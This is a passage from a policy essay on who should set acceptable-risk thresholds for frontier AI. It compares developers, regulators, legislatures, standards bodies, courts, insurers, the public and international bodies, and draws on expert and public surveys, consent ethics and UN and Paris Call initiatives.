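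These estimates are judgements that cannot be checked against past takeovers, because there have been none, and rewording a survey question doubled the median. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single probability of extinction is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and exact outcome are clear. The survey figures do not meet this standard. Christiano's are better because he states a period and defines the event, but they are still one person's judgement. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano also told Patel that developers should pause improvements to their training algorithms until their security was better, though he admitted that this view is not widely held.

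Rough estimates can still support a conclusion when they are far from the limit. If a takeover would kill everybody, the risk would still be ten times HSE's most lenient limit for the public even if Christiano's estimate were 100 times too high. Anyone who wants to show that AI meets that limit has to explain why his estimate is at least 1,000 times too high. These estimates are far too imprecise to decide between Jones's cutoffs of 1.9 and 4.9 per cent, or to show that one company's model is safer than another's.

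Christiano's 10 per cent estimate also allows for the possibility that developers or governments will slow down, and he thinks the risk is significantly higher if they don't. If a regulator followed Jones's more permissive results, accepted a 10 per cent risk and so let development continue at full speed, the estimate would be too low.

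## Choosing who sets the threshold

Frontier AI developers usually choose their own thresholds, test their own models and decide whether to release them. Older industries divide this work so that the company profiting from a risk does not also decide how much of it the public should bear.

### Five tasks for different hands

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing a technology's benefits against the harm it could do. Companies must show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors or independent auditors check. The table divides the work into five tasks.

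| Task | Older industries | Frontier AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tolerable risk | Government agencies | Mostly developers |
| Convert it into technical targets | Agencies, standards bodies and companies | Mostly developers |
| Estimate a system's risk | Companies | Developers |
| Check the estimate | Inspectors and independent auditors | Developers, with some outside testing |
| Decide whether the system exceeds the limit | Agencies, often through licences | Mostly developers |

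How much risk to tolerate is mainly a question of values. A chemist knows better than the people living near a chemical plant how likely a leak is, but has no special authority over how much danger those people should accept. Participants in the OECD discussion at the AI Action Summit acknowledged that every threshold contains value judgements, and that stating a threshold as a probability can hide those judgements.

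Suppose a legislature limits the risk of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people to 1 in 10,000 per year. A regulator divides this equally among ten developers, so each gets 1 in 100,000. One developer estimates its risk at 1 in 200,000, but an auditor notices that the estimate leaves out attacks by people who steal the model. Including those attacks raises the estimate to 1 in 50,000, twice the developer's share, so the regulator withholds permission. If the developer had done all five jobs, the omission might have gone unnoticed.

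The table below compares the candidates for the first task. Its entries are broad judgements, and particular bodies may do better or worse.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountable to | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best on their own models | Severe | Owners | Days | Wherever they operate |
| Regulators | Depends on staff and access | Moderate | Ministers and courts | Months or years | Usually one country |
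| Legislatures | Limited | Lobbying | Voters | Years | Usually one country |
| Standards bodies | Good on engineering | Industry influence | Their members | Years | Wide but mostly voluntary |
| Courts | Depends on expert witnesses | Low | Higher courts | Usually after harm | Limited |
| Insurers | Good where records exist | Moderate | Owners | Months | Wide |
| Exposed public | Best on their own values | They bear the risk | Nobody else | Months | Depends on who takes part |
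| International bodies | Depends on member states | National rivalry | Governments | Years | Widest |

### Developers, regulators and legislatures

Developers can examine a model before anyone else knows it exists, and they can stop a release the same day. If testing reveals a new danger, only the developer may be able to set a limit in time. But the company gains from a release, while much of any harm would fall on others. Ziosi and colleagues mention risk-bearing capacity, a standard technique that measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. The technique is sensible for deciding how much money to borrow, but it is a poor way to set a limit on public danger because a rich company could survive a disaster that killed thousands of other people.

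Developers could reduce this conflict by asking others what risk they would accept. When Stelling and colleagues graded how companies choose a risk tolerance, a company could earn half the marks by consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators. For at least one company, they found no evidence of either. American policy still relies on developers. In September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump and signed an agreement that relies mostly on companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

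Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". A regulator acts under a law that elected politicians passed, can apply the same limit to every company and adjust it as evidence improves, and has to defend its decisions in court. But two competent regulators may set different limits. The American nuclear regulator requires operators to keep the risk of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while Behrens and Özcan give the French limit as 1 in 100,000. On average, a hundred reactors would have one such accident per century at the American limit and one per thousand years at the French limit.

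An AI regulator's main weakness is its dependence on the companies it regulates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of 111 American national security professionals, one of whom complained that policymakers had "no independent capacity for evaluation". Regulators also have their own interests. Officials who hope to work in the industry may be too lenient, and those who expect to be blamed for a disaster but not for a delayed medicine may be too strict.

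A legislature has a better claim than a regulator to decide what society should give up for safety, because voters can remove its members. Ministers who answered to Parliament made the judgement about Canvey Island, and that judgement gave HSE a defensible starting point. But legislatures often act only after people have died. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dam failures, including Teton Dam's in 1976. Lobbying is another problem. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, proposes a limit that would apply to Anthropic itself.

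Elections may also put little pressure on politicians to choose carefully. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A legislature could deal with its slowness by setting a maximum failure probability in law, letting a regulator lower it, and requiring politicians to review it by a set date.

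### Standards bodies, courts and insurers

Standards bodies are good at turning a limit into a test, because engineers from many countries can agree on how to do it. Their standards are also easy to use across borders. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards founded by two UN agencies, gives governments common guidelines that they adapt to their own laws. But a standards committee has no mandate to decide how many deaths are tolerable, and companies can afford to send staff to its meetings more easily than residents can. Standards are also slow to change. The current edition of IEC 61508 will be nearly 17 years old if its successor appears in early 2027.

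Ziosi and colleagues list developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public as the people best placed to work out how to tie AI risk criteria to actual harms. They do not list regulators or legislatures. Leaving them out is reasonable for developing a method, but someone with public authority still has to choose the limit it uses.

Courts are independent of both developers and regulators, and they can make a company disclose documents. They can also set lasting standards. HSE still uses the definition of "reasonably practicable" from the 1949 *Edwards* judgment, but the court heard that case only because a miner had died. Courts decide disputes that people bring to them, and a claimant usually has to prove that the defendant caused a particular injury. Courts are therefore poorly suited to setting a limit on the probability of a catastrophe in advance, but they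 can check whether a regulator followed the law when it set one.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to question a developer's figures. It can also offer a lower premium to a company with better safeguards. But an insurer's willingness to cover a risk does not show that the people exposed to it should tolerate it. The premium may also leave out most of the harm if the policy caps payouts. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average loss is $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's average payout is only $1 million a year, so its premium has to reflect only a hundredth of the expected damage.

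### What 166 experts preferred

Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about such arrangements in September and October 2024, on behalf of the OECD and research groups that included Oxford's AI governance initiative (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

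| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts' distrust of companies fits their ratings of two other statements. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process scored 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey, and the statement that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold scored 1.44.

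The experts strongly supported input from academics (1.43) and gave less support to input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. This lack of knowledge is a good reason not to ask the public to estimate the chance of a cyberattack, but a much weaker reason not to ask what chance they would tolerate.

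The proposal for a single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67, but the experts still supported a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and something like the ALARP duty in between (0.90). They also wanted different thresholds for different harms (1.22), such as deaths and economic damage. Together, these answers resemble HSE's three regions, with separate boundaries for each kind of harm.

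They were much less sure how to justify a risk threshold:

| Basis for a risk threshold | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risks that people accept in everyday activities | −0.02 |

With about 130 answers to each statement, the differences between the first three are far too small to rank them. The Dutch engineers began with the last approach when they took accident statistics as evidence of what society accepts. The experts also gave 0.82 to the statement that limits from other industries may not apply to AI, so they doubted one of the methods they mildly supported.

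Schuett and colleagues describe their results as suggestive rather than authoritative. Most of the people they invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, and nearly half of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. Only 126 to 128 people answered the questions about who should set thresholds. The researchers never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that they were. Many participants worked in universities or civil society, the groups that would probably fill the seats on a panel.

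The statement about panels did not specify how the members would settle a disagreement. If they had to be unanimous, an AI company could veto any limit it disliked. If a majority could decide, whoever appointed the members would strongly influence the result. A safer arrangement is for the panel to recommend a limit and publish its reasons, and for elected politicians to adopt or change the limit. Developers would then estimate the risk. The experts favored accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeded the limit.

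### What risk would the public accept?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters, most Democrats and most Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 per cent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Such answers help a politician decide whether to regulate, but they don't provide a tolerable probability of failure.

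One Australian survey comes closer. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers of 933 people:

- 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.
- Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

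A regulator who relied on the first answer would set a much stricter limit than one who relied on the last. If the other half of the sample would accept a 1 per cent risk, at least 44 per cent of respondents both demanded that AI be as safe as an airliner and accepted a far greater risk. They may have accepted more risk because the later question offered a large benefit. They may also have been thinking of everyday AI products in one question and of superintelligence in the other.

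The comparison in Noetel's title is also shaky because the gap between aviation risk and AI risk, though large, depends on how often people fly. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, and cites forecasts of a 2 to 12 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A person who takes ten flights a year for 75 years has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying on one of them. If a catastrophe would certainly kill that person, a 2 per cent risk is 800 times higher, or 8,000 times higher for someone who flies once a year.

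The support for delay is striking because delay could also lead to deaths. Jones assumes that AI might halve a death rate of 1 per cent a year, in which case waiting ten years would lead to extra deaths equal to about 5 per cent of people now alive. The delay in the question lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, so even if the catastrophe killed everyone, delay would lead to slightly more expected deaths than going ahead. The respondents may believe that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or they may not have thought about the people earlier progress could save.

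People's preferences also differ between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. To measure how much each feature of a rule mattered to people, they asked them to choose between pairs of hypothetical rules with different features. Respondents chose rules that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first.

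Preferences about who should be in charge were only about a quarter as strong. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control to control by technology companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. Richer, better-educated people in senior jobs cared less about safety than others but favoured government control more. This matters for expert panels, whose members would mostly come from that group. The survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, so it does not directly measure opinions about limits on catastrophe.

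Security professionals also seem to think the risk is too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the 111 it surveyed saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill 10 million people or more by 2050. Of those who also stated the highest risk they would accept, 61 per cent put the actual risk at or above their limit. But they were asked what risk they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Someone in another country would bear part of the risk without sharing that aim.

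A citizens' assembly could produce better evidence than a poll. Randomly chosen residents hear from experts, question them and discuss the subject before making recommendations. They would have time to notice inconsistencies in their views, such as asking for the safety of an airliner while accepting a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. An assembly can still miss the people who have the most to lose. If 1 per cent of a population is especially vulnerable, a random group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, so the organisers may need to reserve places for them. The organisers would also need to choose the experts fairly, since the members would depend on their evidence.

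### Does imposing a risk require consent?

In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that AI developers were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). His complaint rests on a familiar moral argument. A surgeon may not perform an operation with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death unless the patient agrees, even if it would benefit the patient. A company that exposes strangers to a similar risk, partly for its own profit, would seem to need their permission even more.

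According to this argument, a person's safety is theirs to give up. If nobody may injure me without my consent, it seems wrong to let somebody risk my life and then call the risk harmless because I survived. A large benefit to other people does not remove this objection, since I never agreed to take the risk for their sake.

A rule that required everyone's consent would forbid almost everything. A driver puts every pedestrian on the road at slight risk, and an aircraft endangers the people beneath it. If only one person in a million refused to accept some risk from AI, about 8,200 people worldwide would refuse, and each could stop the technology for everyone else. The rule would also forbid a halt to AI development, because some patients would die without the medicines it might have produced, and they did not consent to that risk either.

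A more workable principle allows a risk without individual consent if the risk is part of a practice that benefits the people exposed and whose dangers are shared fairly. Drivers endanger one another, but most people gain from being able to travel and from the goods that lorries deliver. The Dutch policy factor reflects part of this idea, because it allows a higher risk for people who benefit from the activity.

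The principle can give a different result from cost-benefit analysis. Suppose AI increases everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, while AI medicine reduces it by 3 in 10,000 for the half of the world that can get it. The average reduction is 1.5 in 10,000, which is more than the added risk, so the technology passes a simple cost-benefit test. But the half without the medicine would only become less safe. To treat them fairly, the developers or their governments would have to share the medicine or reduce the risk.

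Somebody must still judge what counts as a fair share under this principle. A company might regard a free chatbot as fair compensation for a risk of catastrophe, and many users might disagree. Children and future generations cannot take part in the decision. An elected legislature can make that judgement for its citizens, including those who voted against it, as it does with taxes, but it has no comparable authority over people abroad.

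### Who speaks for people in other countries?

Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the United States alone set a limit on the risk of human extinction from its AI companies, about 96 per cent of the people at risk would have no vote on it. Their own governments could do little to protect them by setting stricter limits. If one country limited its companies' total risk to 1 in a million per year and another allowed 1 in 1,000, people in both could face a risk of slightly more than 1 in 1,000 per year.

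International bodies have the best claim to speak for everyone, but they depend on governments to carry out their decisions. The UN has created two bodies for AI. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, while an Independent International Scientific Panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The panel could help estimate risk and check estimates. Countries can use the Dialogue to discuss the tolerable level of risk, but its first meeting, in July, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online.

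At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of computer chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. This would share AI's benefits more widely, as the fairness principle requires, but it would not make the technology safer. Guterres's suggested starting point was agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to the Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), but he did not propose a tolerable probability.

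Two weeks earlier, France had issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised ways to shut systems down, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak to be effective.

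These promises would still be useful. Outside testing could show whether a developer's estimate is too low, and an alert from one country could prevent the same accident in another. But no signatory gave up the power to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, did not sign. Public opinion may make it harder to persuade them to join. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in five of the seven countries they studied preferred international rules to national ones, while people in the United States had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules.

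Nuclear regulation is a partial model. The International Atomic Energy Agency writes safety standards and inspects facilities, but many of its standards are not binding, and it leaves specific risk thresholds to national regulators. That works fairly well for reactors, because the country that chooses the limit usually bears much of the harm from an accident. For a risk to all of humanity, governments would have to agree on a total acceptable risk and divide it among themselves, and inspectors would have to be able to check that each country stayed within its share.
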